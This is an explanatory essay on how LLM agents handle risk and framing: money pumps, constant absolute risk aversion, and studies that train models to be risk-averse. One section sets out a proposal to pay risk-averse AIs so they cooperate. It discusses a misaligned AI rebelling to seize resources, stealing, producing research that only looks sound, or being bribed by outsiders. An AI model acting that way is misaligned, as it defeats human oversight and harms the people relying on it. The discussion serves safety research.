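To show that a reference point guides a model's choices, and that the result is more than a product of one prompt, an experimenter needs to:

- describe every choice in both gain wording and loss wording, with "exactly" before each number so that it cannot mean a minimum;
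- present the choice as ordinary work, and name the experiment only in a separate set of runs;
- write several new stories, so that the result does not depend on a famous problem or a single plot;
- change the starting balance while keeping the possible final balances the same;
- swap the order of the options, which alone changed the sure amount that Claude Opus 5 would accept by nearly 10% of the gamble's average in Mikaelson and colleagues' test;
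- ask each question many times, and report how often the model picks each option.

A small experiment can include all of these. Suppose an agent manages a parts depot that has 100 credits and is disputing another 100 with a supplier. The agent can settle for a fixed share of the disputed credits or go to arbitration, which has an even chance of awarding the depot all of them or none. Settling for 48 would leave the depot with 148 credits, while arbitration would leave it with either 200 or 100.

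Until the case closes, the disputed credits are with the supplier, with the depot, or half with each. The depot's balance today is therefore 100, 200 or 150, but the possible final balances stay the same. Gain wording gives the number of disputed credits the depot will end up with, and loss wording the number it will end up without. Both make sense whoever holds the credits now. With the value function from the first section, an agent that counts from today's balance would choose as follows:

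| Settlement offered | Balance 100 | Balance 150 | Balance 200 | Agent that compares averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | arbitration | settle | arbitration | arbitration |
| 48 | settle | settle | arbitration | arbitration |
| 52 | settle | settle | arbitration | settle |
| 60 | settle | settle | settle | settle |

If the reference point is the current balance, choices should change with the balance and stay the same under both wordings. If the wording sets the reference point, gain wording should produce the choices in the column for 100 and loss wording should produce the choices in the column for 200, whatever the balance. An agent that compares averages should make the same choices regardless of balance or wording.

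The balance of 150 also measures loss aversion, because arbitration can leave the depot better or worse off than it is today. An agent with a λ of 2.25 accepts any settlement above about 38, compared with a minimum of 50 for an agent with a λ of 1.

A model might settle in all four rows at every balance, much as gpt-oss-120B kept taking the sure option. It could be using the security level as its reference point or always preferring certainty. An extra offer of 20 would distinguish the two, because an agent that uses the security level should refuse anything below about 28.

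The experiment needs 144 prompts, one for each combination of three balances, two wordings, four settlements, two orders and three stories. Collecting 30 answers to each prompt gives 4,320 answers, and repeating everything with the experiment named doubles that. For any one balance and settlement, the wording gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points. This assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same story probably are not, so adding stories would help more than adding repeats.

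The experimenter could then estimate the reference point and λ from two of the stories and use them to predict the model's choices in the third. If these predictions are about as good as predictions based on the third story itself, the estimated reference point and λ describe a disposition that carries over at least to new stories of this kind.

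## Utility functions that give the same choice from any starting point

Suppose an agent holds a contract that will pay its user $40, and values money by the curve in the first section. A website offers, for $1, to replace the contract with a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The offer mentions only winnings, so the agent measures gains and losses from $0. Keeping the $40 has a value of 25.69. The flip, which leaves the agent $99 up or $1 down after the fee, has a value of 27.39, so the agent pays. Before the coin lands, a second message offers to restore the "guaranteed $40" for another $1, and the agent now measures from $40. Keeping the flip has a value of −11.45. Going back leaves the agent $2 short after both fees, which has a value of −4.14, so it pays again and ends up with $38 instead of the original $40.

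Economists and philosophers use the term "money pump" for a series of trades like this, which each look worthwhile at the time but together are certain to leave the trader with less. If the website sends the same two messages again, the agent loses another $2. In the third round the agent refuses, because it counts the earlier fees as losses and another fee would add to them. An agent that measured gains and losses from its new balance after each fee would never refuse.

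The same loss can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a user has two agents, one holding a sure $40 and the other a coin flip. If the first measures gains and losses from $0 and the second from $40, each pays $1 to swap. After the swap, the user still has one sure $40 and one coin flip, but is $2 poorer.

### What the money pump assumes

The pump works only if the agent judges each offer separately, pays for whatever it prefers at that moment, and changes its preference even though the possible payoffs stay the same. It also assumes the user would rather have $40 than $38, which few people would dispute.

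An agent that looked ahead could avoid this loss. If it foresees that it will buy back the $40, it refuses the first swap, which would amount to paying $2 for nothing. But it would have to predict which reference point it will use after reading a message it hasn't seen yet. It would also keep the $40 while preferring the flip, so it would still miss the option it wants because of its instability.

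Another reply is that paying to change one's mind isn't always a mistake. Someone who sells her skis in spring and buys another pair in autumn loses money on the two trades, but she had a reason for each. The agent would also have a reason if it had learned between the messages that its user has a bill to pay tomorrow. But in the example it has learned only a new way to describe the same $40.

People rarely encounter such a money pump, and one may doubt that anybody would bother to run one. But an agent that buys and sells online is probably more exposed than a person, because the software it trades with can try hundreds of wordings with almost no effort.

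An agent that always takes the $40 is as safe from this pump as one that always takes the flip, so the argument does not show which choice is better.

### The trouble with total wealth

An agent that values final wealth should make the same choice after either message, since both describe the same final amounts. But it has to add the same wealth to the payoffs every time, because for most utility functions the choice depends on how much it adds. Suppose an agent with the logarithmic utility of the first section is offered a sure $40 or an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it has $10, it compares a final $50 with an even chance of $110 or $10, and takes the sure amount. If it has $1,000, it takes the gamble. The choice switches when its starting wealth is exactly $80.

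This is reasonable for a person, who can afford more risk as she gets richer, but awkward for an agent, whose wealth could be defined in several ways. For example, the session budget might be $10, while the user has $1,000 in an account and also owns a house. If one message drew attention to the session budget and the next mentioned the account, the pump could start again.

### Constant absolute risk aversion

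One family of utility functions avoids the problem. Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the utility of wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α is a positive number that sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose the agent starts with s and an option adds x. Because e^(−α(s + x)) equals e^(−αs) × e^(−αx), the option's expected utility is

1 − e^(−αs) × (the average of e^(−αx))

The starting level s appears only in the factor e^(−αs), which is positive and the same for every option. The option with the lowest average of e^(−αx) therefore has the highest expected utility for any value of s. The agent makes the same choice whether s is its true wealth, a balance on the screen or a reference point suggested by the wording, as long as it uses the same s for every option.

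With α at 0.01 and starting wealth s at zero, the sure $40 has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.4) = 0.330. The flip has an expected utility of half of 1 − e^(−1), or 0.316, so the agent takes the $40. At a starting wealth of $1,000, both utilities are above 0.9999, but the $40 still has the higher one. The table gives the sure amount that the agent would value as much as the flip.

| Wealth before the choice | Logarithmic utility | Choice | CARA, α = 0.01 | Choice |
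|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $23.17 | sure $40 | $37.99 | sure $40 |
| $80 | $40.00 | indifferent | $37.99 | sure $40 |
| $1,000 | $48.81 | flip | $37.99 | sure $40 |
| $10,000 | $49.88 | flip | $37.99 | sure $40 |

The agent can be less cautious than this and still be consistent. With any α below about 0.0082, it takes the flip at every level of wealth.

The name CARA comes from a standard measure of caution, −u″(w)/u′(w), which compares how fast the utility curve bends with how fast it rises. This measure equals α at every level of wealth for the CARA function. For logarithmic utility it equals 1/w, so caution decreases as wealth grows.

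The same algebra applies to lives. If an agent had a CARA utility function over the number of survivors in the disease problem, switching from counting up from 600 deaths to counting down from 600 people alive would change only s, so the agent's wording gap would be zero.

The agent's choice stays the same when its starting level changes, but its caution still depends heavily on the stakes. With α at 0.01, it prefers a coin flip for $10 to a sure $4, but a sure $40 to a coin flip for $100. No amount of money can raise its utility above 1, so an even chance of winning any amount is worth no more to it than a sure $69.31. Large losses affect it even more strongly. If it held $1,000, it would pay up to about $540 to remove a 1% chance of losing it all.

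### The proposal to train AIs this way

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that AI companies should consider training their models to approximate this function. Their opening example is also a choice between $40 and an even chance of $100, and they set α to 0.01 for illustration. They define an agent's wealth as its net worth plus the present discounted value of its future payments, which is what those payments are worth today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a promise of $110 in a year adds $100 to wealth now.

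A trainer cannot observe most of what a model might count in its starting point, such as past earnings, expected earnings, or the money of other running copies of itself. None of this matters if the trainer wants CARA behaviour. Any known amount is part of s, which does not affect the choice. An uncertain amount Z also has no effect if it is independent of the gambles on offer, because the average of e^(−α(x + Z)) is then the average of e^(−αx) times the average of e^(−αZ), and the second factor is the same for every option. The trainer can therefore mark an answer right or wrong from the offered amounts alone. To mark the $40 question for logarithmic utility, the trainer would have to know whether the model thinks it has more than $80.

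Thornley and MacAskill point out that constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) is the only form of risk aversion that gives the same choice from any starting point. They accept that it describes people badly, since most people take more risks as they get richer. But they consider CARA's constancy an advantage in an AI, because the AI will not take more risks as it gets richer.

These utility functions are meant to make AI agents safer. Suppose an AI has goals that its developers did not intend, and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the world's resources if it rebels. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. If the AI is risk-neutral, people would have to promise it about 98% of those resources to get it to cooperate. If it has an α of 0.01, a promise of about $394 is enough.

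Many values of α would serve this purpose. An AI with an α of 0.000001 is almost risk-neutral about sums near $1,000, and would still cooperate for about $3.94 million. But too high a value can lead the AI to steal. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It would cooperate with an α of 0.01 but steal with an α of 0.1.

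Thornley and MacAskill want to pay AIs in real resources, such as money or computing time, rather than in points that the developer controls. Points would be free, but a model could be cautious about points and still gamble with whatever else it cares about. Real resources are useful for almost any goal. Suppose a rational AI wants only paperclips, values each one equally and can always turn a dollar into one paperclip. It will be risk-neutral about dollars. Training that makes it cautious about dollars has to change what it wants, what it believes a dollar can buy, or how rationally it acts. The last two changes would hurt its performance on other tasks, so they conjecture that training would mostly change what it wants.

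If they are right, experiments with game points are weak evidence of how a model treats money. Mikaelson and colleagues' tokens, for example, were mostly points in a game.

### Objections and replies

Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything looks foolish, so a clever AI might reason its way out of this preference. Thornley and MacAskill agree that the preference seems unwise but reply that it has none of the defects that usually lead an agent to revise its preferences. A CARA agent maximises expected utility, so it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, four standard conditions for consistent choice between gambles. The usual money pumps work against agents that violate one of these conditions, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

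That defence works equally well for logarithmic utility with a fixed measure of wealth. CARA differs in how it treats repeated bets. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse one such flip but accept a hundred, which together earn $12,500 on average and lose money only about 7% of the time. Other kinds of risk-averse agent can also have reason to take more risk when they expect many bets. A CARA agent that refuses one flip also refuses a hundred independent flips. Its attitude to risk is therefore more stable, but it turns down a package most investors would want.

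An AI that applies this extreme dislike of large losses to human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because it slightly raises the risk of a disaster. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI could use its pay to reduce the harm from a disaster, and that it values this almost as much as preventing one. They calculate that it will follow instructions that roughly double the risk if it is more than 50% sure that it could reduce the harm, and will tolerate a tenfold increase if it is 90% sure. They concede that some instructions might multiply a very low risk by a thousand, and advise companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

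Other critics worry that the scheme only postpones a rebellion until the AI is strong enough to be nearly certain of success. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payment would not restrain such an AI, but they hope that weaker AIs will do the research needed to make stronger ones safe. A reader of Forethought's newsletter added that the public would lose its "warning shots", failed early rebellions that alert people to the danger. The reply was that an AI could reveal its unintended goals in exchange for payment, which would warn people without the damage. Some critics find this too optimistic, since people would take a failed attempt to seize power much more seriously than a confession that a laboratory had paid for. Their argument seems stronger, although waiting for an attempt to fail means accepting the risk that one succeeds.

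Paying an AI may also produce work that only looks good. If nobody can yet tell whether a piece of safety research is sound, an AI that works for money has no reason to prefer sound research to research that merely pleases people. The proposed remedy is a basic wage for following instructions and a later bonus once people can judge the work. The bonus helps if the AI believes that people will eventually judge correctly and still be there to pay. At the same 51% trust and a 10% discount rate, a payment due in five years would have to be about $633 instead of $394.

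Finally, someone other than the developers could bribe or threaten the AI. Thornley and MacAskill answer that a CARA agent cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size, and that developers can build a record of keeping their promises. This answer works less well against a threat to destroy what the AI already has, because the AI would give up a lot to avoid even a small chance of a large loss. In discussion of the report, Thornley argued that developers can watch the AI more closely than an outsider can, and could promise to compensate it for reporting threats.

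All of these replies assume that training produces something close to the intended function.

### Where the invariance fails

The derivation requires all the options to share one starting level. If each option has its own, the factors e^(−αs) differ and no longer cancel. Suppose a prompt describes the sure option as giving up $60 of a $100 deposit, and the flip as a chance to win $100 or nothing. An agent that measures each option from the starting level in its description scores the sure option at 1 − e^(0.6) = −0.822 and the flip at 0.316, so it chooses the flip. If the prompt had described the sure option as receiving $40, the same agent would have chosen that instead. The disappointment theories in the first section, in which each option's own average is the reference point, cause a similar failure. Any sure amount scores zero and the flip scores −0.128, so the agent would rather have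 a sure $1 than the flip.

An agent's other money has no effect on its choice only if that money is independent of the gamble. Suppose an agent with an α of 0.01 can take a sure $30 or flip a coin for $100 or nothing. On its own, the agent flips, because the flip is worth $37.99 to it. Now suppose that nine copies of the agent have already made the same bet on the same coin, and that the agent counts their winnings as its own. It takes the $30, which guarantees it something if the coin lands the wrong way. If the copies had bet on separate coins, it would still flip. So a trainer can ignore the resources of other copies only when the copies face separate risks, which is not a safe assumption for agents that trade in the same market.

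Units matter because α is a rate per dollar. If an agent reads $40 and $100 as 4,000 and 10,000 cents but still uses an α of 0.01, it values the flip at 69 cents. If it works in thousands of dollars with the same α, it becomes almost risk-neutral and takes the flip. Software that handles several currencies could make either mistake. An agent with logarithmic utility makes the same choices when every amount, including wealth, is converted from dollars to cents, but its choices depend on its starting level. Only a risk-neutral agent is safe from errors about both the starting level and the unit.

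An agent that misreads its options can choose wrongly whatever its utility function. The CARA agent takes the flip instead of the $40 if it believes the coin lands heads 53% of the time. An agent that takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 is evaluating a different option from the one its user meant. Reasoning models may make fewer of these errors, but an agent with a consistent utility function can still show a wording gap if it reads the two versions differently.

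### Whose risk attitude an agent should have

The CARA proposal concerns an AI's attitude to risk with its own money, which may differ from its attitude to risk with a user's. Thornley and MacAskill compare the AI with hedge-fund traders, who are cautious with their savings but whose bonuses push them towards risk neutrality with the fund's money. A small commission would push the AI towards risk neutrality with its user's money in the same way. Suppose an agent with an α of 0.01 receives 1% of whatever its user gets. If the user can have either $40 or an even chance of $100, the agent stands to receive either 40 cents or an even chance of $1. The gamble is worth almost 50 cents to the agent, so it takes the gamble, as a risk-neutral user would want. A different payment formula could make the agent more cautious with the user's money.

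That method works only on an agent that cares about pay. For any other agent, a developer or user has to decide directly how much risk it should take with the user's money. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of two diners, Nate and Kate, who agree that one restaurant is more than twice as good as another and that the better one has a table half the time. Nate takes a chance on the better restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant given only their tastes and the odds would make the same choice for both, which would be wrong for one of them.

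The philosopher Johanna Thoma distinguishes three views of what someone who decides for another person should do. Under the deferential view, the decision-maker should adopt the other person's attitude to risk as far as possible. Under the permissive view, the decision-maker may use any reasonable attitude, including their own. Under the required view, an outside standard, such as a legal duty or a theory of rational choice, fixes the attitude.

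Which view fits depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious saver whose adviser secretly makes a reckless bet with her retirement money and wins. She is richer, so she has lost nothing if she was cautious only to have money later, but she has lost something if she also cares about how much risk she runs. They argue that deference suits an agent that represents its user, for instance by writing her e-mails, because it is supposed to act as she would. An agent that works more like a tool can reasonably follow a different strategy if it gets her what she wants.

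Deference can also be ambiguous, because a person may dislike short-term losses and also fear being poor in retirement. In a brokerage firm's illustration that Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio and $892,028 in an aggressive one. The worst loss was 14% in the conservative portfolio and 44.4% in the aggressive one. An agent that avoided every short-term loss for that person would make being poor in retirement more likely.

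The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that an agent that doesn't know its user's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is a driver whose back seatbelts are broken, who needs the passengers' permission to drive without the belts but not to repair them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that an over-cautious agent also harms its user by depriving her of possible gains, and that treating this as a smaller harm is already risk-averse. The dispute also involves a reference point, because ending up with $40 instead of $100 counts as a forgone gain if the user starts from $40 and as a loss if she starts from $100.

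### Finding out what the user wants

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts for another whose wishes it cannot fully observe. The model has to infer what its user wants from prompts, past behaviour and demographic details.

Where a user hasn't specified her attitude to risk, an AI agent uses its model's default. According to *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), Llama's answers to an investor questionnaire were the most conservative, Gemini's were moderate and GPT's were moderately aggressive. When assigned an investor profile, all three gave higher risk scores for young or rich investors and lower ones for those with no experience. A user who says nothing about herself therefore gets a risk attitude that depends on which company's model she uses, and a user who mentions her age may get one based on a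 stereotype.

Asking users directly how willing they are to take risks works better than having them choose between gambles, as economists do. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against using gambles because people find such questions hard, and their answers vary with the method and often fail to predict what they do. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks gave a fairly reliable picture of their overall attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest sorting users into five broad classes on a scale from 0 to 10. For an international flight, an agent would get the most cautious class to the airport six hours early, the middle class three hours early and the boldest one hour early. It could then adjust for each area of life, without assuming that a user who is willing to risk missing a flight wants to take similar risks with her pension.

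*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) proposes matching the model more closely to the person or company using it. Developers would survey the user, fit a utility function to the answers and train the model to choose by it. Because such answers are unreliable, Clatterbuck and colleagues expect broad classes of risk attitudes to work better than learning alone. They lean towards letting users choose from a menu of agents with fixed risk attitudes, which also lets developers leave out reckless settings.

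Simply telling an agent to be cautious can have side effects. In the sealed-bid auctions studied in *Engineering Simplicity*, the best bid does not depend on the bidder's attitude to risk. Agents told to be risk-averse still bid 4.71 too little on average, compared with 2.67 without the instruction, and Claude bid 8.40 too much when told to seek risk. An agent needs to know both its user's attitude to risk and when that attitude is relevant.

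The agent's situation can also give it interests that the user doesn't share. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose run ends when they use up their resources, which changes the risks they can rationally take. If a user could easily top up the budget, she might not want her agent to treat running out as a disaster.

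### The user's reference point as information

A user's reference point sometimes reflects a real consequence, and the agent should then include that consequence in the payoffs. Suppose a user needs $100 for a bill tomorrow and will owe a $20 late fee if she is short. The sure $40 is now worth $20 to her after the fee, and the flip leaves her with either $100 or a $20 debt. Even the CARA agent with an α of 0.01 now takes the flip, which has an expected utility of 0.205, compared with 0.181 for the sure payment. The agent responds to her goal without using a reference point, and it makes the same choice however the options are worded.

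In other cases a shortfall causes only disappointment, as when a user expects $100 because she got that much last time. If the disappointment matters to her, an agent that represents her has some reason to take it into account, although someone who thinks risk attitudes matter only as a means to an end would have the agent ignore it. The agent can take it into account and still choose consistently. If it keeps her reference point fixed at $100, then under the value function from the first section it chooses the flip unless the sure amount is at least about $54.51, however a seller describes the options. The pump works only if the reference point moves, so keeping it fixed is enough to stop the pump.

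When the sure amount is $54, an agent that respects her reference point takes the flip and gives up $4 on average. A user who understood this might accept it for a single small payment but not for a decision that the agent will repeat a thousand times.

An agent has the least reason to defer to its user's reference point when that point came from the wording of an offer. Few people would want their agent to give in to a sales message just because they might have done so themselves. The agent could therefore change the recorded reference point when its user reports a new goal or a change in circumstances, but not when a seller rephrases an offer. The user's answers may depend on wording too. If she chooses the cautious option when the agent describes the outcomes as gains and the risky one when it describes them as losses, the agent could show her the final amounts under both options and ask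 again.

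## Attempts to make a model's risk attitude stable

A CARA utility function can make a model choose the same way from any starting point, but only if the model follows it. Researchers have tried to stabilize models' risk attitudes by rewriting the question before the model reads it, describing an attitude in the prompt, and training the model to have one.

An agent's risk attitude can be stable across stakes or across descriptions. It is stable across stakes if the utility function that fits the agent's choices between small gambles also predicts its choices when the prizes are millions of dollars. It is stable across descriptions if the agent makes the same choice however someone describes the same final amounts.

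An agent can have one of these properties without the other. An agent that is cautious with sums up to $1,000 and reckless above that, whatever the wording, is constant across descriptions but does not generalise. An agent that is cautious when an offer mentions winnings but gambles when it mentions losses could still pass every test with large prizes if the questions mention only winnings.

### Rewriting the question

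Zhang and colleagues' study of high-stakes advice includes a direct test of changing the input. Its 240 scenarios cover health, finance, careers and law. In one, a user is considering investing $8,000 of her $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. She mentions either a 60% chance that the investment will have a positive financial outcome or a 40% chance that it will not, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

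The wording changed the advice in about a third of the matched sets. In 92% of these changes, the model went from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no" when the user mentioned the chance of failure. Loss wording makes people bolder in the disease problem, but here it made the models more cautious. This is probably because the user describes only the risky action, so mentioning failure makes that action look worse without changing how the alternative looks. The kind of shift in reference point that prospect theory describes would not explain this difference.

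Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice in 33% of the sets, although it belongs to the group of reasoning models that Ge and colleagues found almost unaffected by wording. Unlike the gambles in their study, the startup scenario doesn't say how much the user could make or lose, so a model can't calculate which advice is better.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 32 scenarios written in a conversational style. In the first, they instructed the models to work out the probabilities of success and failure and ignore the wording. In the second, they replaced the user's sentence with a standard one that gives both probabilities.

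| What the model read | Advice differed between gain and loss wording |
|---|---|
| The user's sentence | 34.2% |
| The user's sentence, with the instruction | 22.8% |
| The standard sentence | 6.7% |

The standard sentence was almost certain to succeed because it is identical for both wordings. The model receives the same prompt twice, so its answers can differ only through randomness. When Zhang and colleagues repeated an unaltered prompt, the answers differed 7.1% of the time. The result with the standard sentence confirms that the wording caused most of the disagreement, and it gives developers a practical remedy. But the model is as sensitive as before to any description that the software fails to rewrite.

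In the experiment, the researchers knew where each prompt stated its probability. Software that reads real messages would have to find the probability in sentences like "two of the five people I know who tried this regretted it". The standard sentence also has to mention one outcome first, and it mentions success. This order could favour one kind of advice even if the advice is consistent. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can give consistent advice that is wrong for the user.

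The same idea could apply to outcomes. A standard version of the disease problem would give both the survivors and the deaths for every option, as some of Chandramouli and Gernand's information cards did. An offer of money could list the user's possible final amounts. These changes would remove the gain or loss wording but leave the starting balance, the earlier results and the resource labels elsewhere in the agent's text. Removing those too could hide facts the agent needs, such as whether it can still recover a loss. Zhang and colleagues tested only single questions, so their results do not show how the remedy would work in an agent with a long session history.

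### Describing an attitude in the prompt

A developer can also tell the model how cautious to be. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen gave six small models a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance. With a neutral prompt, all six scored in the "average" band. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with that prompt, 44.6 when the prompt encouraged risk taking, and 15.9 when it encouraged caution. Scores changed much less for models that weren't trained to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 27.8 with the neutral prompt, 31.2 when encouraged to take risks, and 21.4 when encouraged to be cautious.

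The prompts moved the scores in the intended direction, but "be cautious" does not specify how cautious to be. Behaviour also differed where scores were similar. Wang, Li and Chen had the models choose between pairs of lotteries and fitted a wide range of utility functions to the answers. The best function predicted 94% of new choices by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60% of those by a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1. Guessing would predict 50%.

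CARA was not the best fit for any of the six models. A family that includes logarithmic utility fit two Qwen models best, so their choices could still depend on how much of their wealth a prompt mentions.

Two questions in the questionnaire can also be used to test whether a respondent's risk attitude is stable. In one, she receives $1,000 and chooses between a further $500 for sure and an even chance of a further $1,000. In the other, she receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for sure and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. A total score adds the two answers, so it cannot show whether they agree. Comparing them would require no new data, although a single pair of questions is weak evidence.

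Wang, Li and Chen compared prompts with two other ways of changing a model's risk attitude: putting examples of choices in the prompt, and training the model to agree with a chosen utility function. They created the training data by using the function to choose the better lottery in each pair. Training was the most stable and effective method, prompts changed the attitude only roughly, and examples gave unstable results. They then used a second questionnaire, about risks in different areas of life, to test whether a trained attitude carried over to other subjects. This is a useful check, but an attitude that carries over from lotteries to health or sport can still depend on whether a question mentions gains or losses.

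*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models took suitable risks for personas with different characteristics. The models made reasonable decisions in simple settings but did worse in more complex ones. A model that follows a persona well should change its choices when the person changes, but not when only the wording changes. Matching personas tests only the first of these abilities. Training for it could even make models more sensitive to wording, because a model that has learned to associate "retired" with caution may become cautious whenever the word appears, even if the person whose money is at stake isn't retired.

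### Training on small gambles

The Forethought report proposes training AIs to be cautious about resources so that people could pay them to cooperate. Trainers can't offer an AI a real chance to seize the world's resources, so it would have to learn caution from small gambles and apply it to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether caution carries over in this way. Elliott Thornley co-wrote both the report and the paper.

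Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. The correct answer was the option that an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and a risk-aversion coefficient (α) of 0.01 would choose. They then tested the model on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The "cooperate" option offered a higher chance of a smaller prize, and the other option offered a lower chance of a far larger one.

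| Method | How it works | Chose "cooperate" at the highest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates 1,000 worked answers that calculate CARA utility | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but 300 of the questions have two or three equally good options | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns from 600 pairs of answers to prefer the CARA answer to the risk-neutral one | 52% |
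| Activation steering | Researchers add a direction to the model's activations as it answers | 39% |

The ties made no clear difference in this test, even though a tie, where both options are equally good, carries more information than an ordinary question. If the right answer is to take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, the model learns only that the flip is worth less than $40. From a tie between the flip and a sure $37.99, it learns almost exactly what the flip is worth.

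The rise from 2% to 70% is large, and the researchers found similar effects in four other small models. But an AI that cooperated 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, would cooperate ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues conclude that the caution is not yet consistent enough to serve as a safeguard.

The tests with the largest prizes are also easier than they seem. At an α of 0.01, every prize above $1,000 has a utility of more than 0.9999, so the target agent picks the option with the best chance of winning. A model that has learned to pick the most likely win would give the same answers without having a utility function. Their answers differ when the safe option pays very little. Offered $5 for sure or a 75% chance of $600, the model would take the $5, but the CARA agent would gamble because the gamble has an expected utility of 0.748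 and the $5 has a utility of only 0.049.

### Training a character

Another approach trains a model to be a certain kind of agent, without showing it any gambles in the format of the test. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) starts with a constitution, a short list of first-person statements about the model's attitude to its own resources. One begins "I am risk-averse, not timid" and describes the model as willing to take small risks that are clearly worthwhile. The constitution also includes the CARA formula with an α of 0.01 and a commitment to write out the calculation before choosing.

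They wrote 12 versions, which differed in style, in the number of worked examples, and in whether they listed values of the utility function. They used each version to train four open-weight models with a method called on-policy distillation:

1. The researchers run the same model in two roles. The teacher has the constitution in its prompt. The student doesn't, but has a small set of extra weights that training can change.
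2. The student answers 32 open-ended questions, four times each. One asks whether to take a 20% raise at a less secure job.
3. For every token in each answer, the researchers calculate how likely the student and the teacher were to write that token at that point.
4. They adjust the extra weights so that the student becomes more likely to write the tokens that the teacher favours, and less likely to write the others.
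5. They repeat this 500 times, with new answers from the student each time.

The adjustment depends on a score for each token:

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student had a 20% chance of writing a word and the teacher 40%, the score is +0.69 and the word becomes more likely. If the teacher's chance was 10%, the score is −0.69 and the word becomes less likely. "On-policy" means the student learns from its own answers instead of copying answers from another source. By the end of training, the student should behave as though the constitution were still in its prompt.

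Dhoot and colleagues compared these students with models they had trained directly on the small gambles with three of the earlier methods. They first tested both groups on menus of gambles with medium, high and astronomical prizes. Then they changed the format by hiding the choice in a longer work task, having the model act through a software tool, giving the odds in words, or asking the model to divide a budget. The table gives the share of answers that match the CARA agent's choice.

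| Model | Menus, untrained | Menus, character | Menus, best direct method | New formats, untrained | New formats, character | New formats, best direct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 69% | 55% | 89% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 43% | 28% | 95% | 50% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 66% | 47% | 77% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 89% | 53% | 75% | 83% |

The comparison somewhat favours character training, because the character column shows the best of 12 constitutions on the menus, whereas each direct method had one run. The 69% for Qwen3.5-9B also leaves out some answers that the scoring program could not read.

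Character training generalised better than the direct methods in the two Qwen models, the same two in which it had worked less well on the menus. The instructions may explain this. On the menus, a system prompt told every model to think briefly and return only the label of its choice, but the trained students had no such prompt in the new formats. When the Qwen students divided a budget, their typical answers were about 3,900 and 2,500 tokens long. They may have learned to calculate more than to be cautious, so that their caution disappears when they cannot calculate at length. Running both sets of questions with the same system prompt would test this.

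Gemma-4-31B matched the CARA agent every time in three of the new formats but never when it divided a budget, where it typically put nothing into the gamble. Dhoot and colleagues also gave it 64 choices in which the gamble was the right answer. The trained student got none right, although the untrained model had got all 64. A model that always takes the safest option would produce exactly these scores. The student's 91% on the menus may therefore owe more to a general tendency to avoid gambles than to the utility function in its constitution, despite the constitution's line about not being timid.

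Constitutions written as statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better in all four models than those written as procedures, such as "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control, I start by…". In Gemma-4-31B, the six constitutions written as statements averaged 80% on the menus, compared with 57% for the six written as procedures.

### Own resources and users' money

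According to the constitution, the model's caution applies only to its own resources, and it should maximise a user's average payoff if that is what the user wants. Gemma-4-31B largely kept to this distinction. Training raised its share of CARA choices from 23% to 81% when its own processor time was at stake, but only from 21% to 26% when a user's money was at stake. After tie training on small gambles, the same model made the CARA choice with a user's money 81% of the time. That would suit some users but impose the AI's caution on others.

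The distinction did not hold in every model. In Gemma-4-12B, character training raised the share with a user's money from 23% to 57%. A written description may help a model separate its own attitude from its user's, but a developer would have to check each model.

Training also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards, although the constitution does not mention this preference. Qwen3.8-27B preferred the immediate reward in 33% of its answers before training and in an average of 72% afterward, across the 12 constitutions. About half of this rise may come from the training method, because the share also reached 53% after training on an unrelated character who looks after a small mineral museum. The change could undermine the plan to pay AIs a bonus years later, since an impatient AI would need a larger bonus.

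### Larger stakes and new descriptions

Both 2026 training studies show that caution can carry over to much larger stakes, though not reliably. Their tests provide little evidence on whether a model stays equally cautious when the same choice is described differently.

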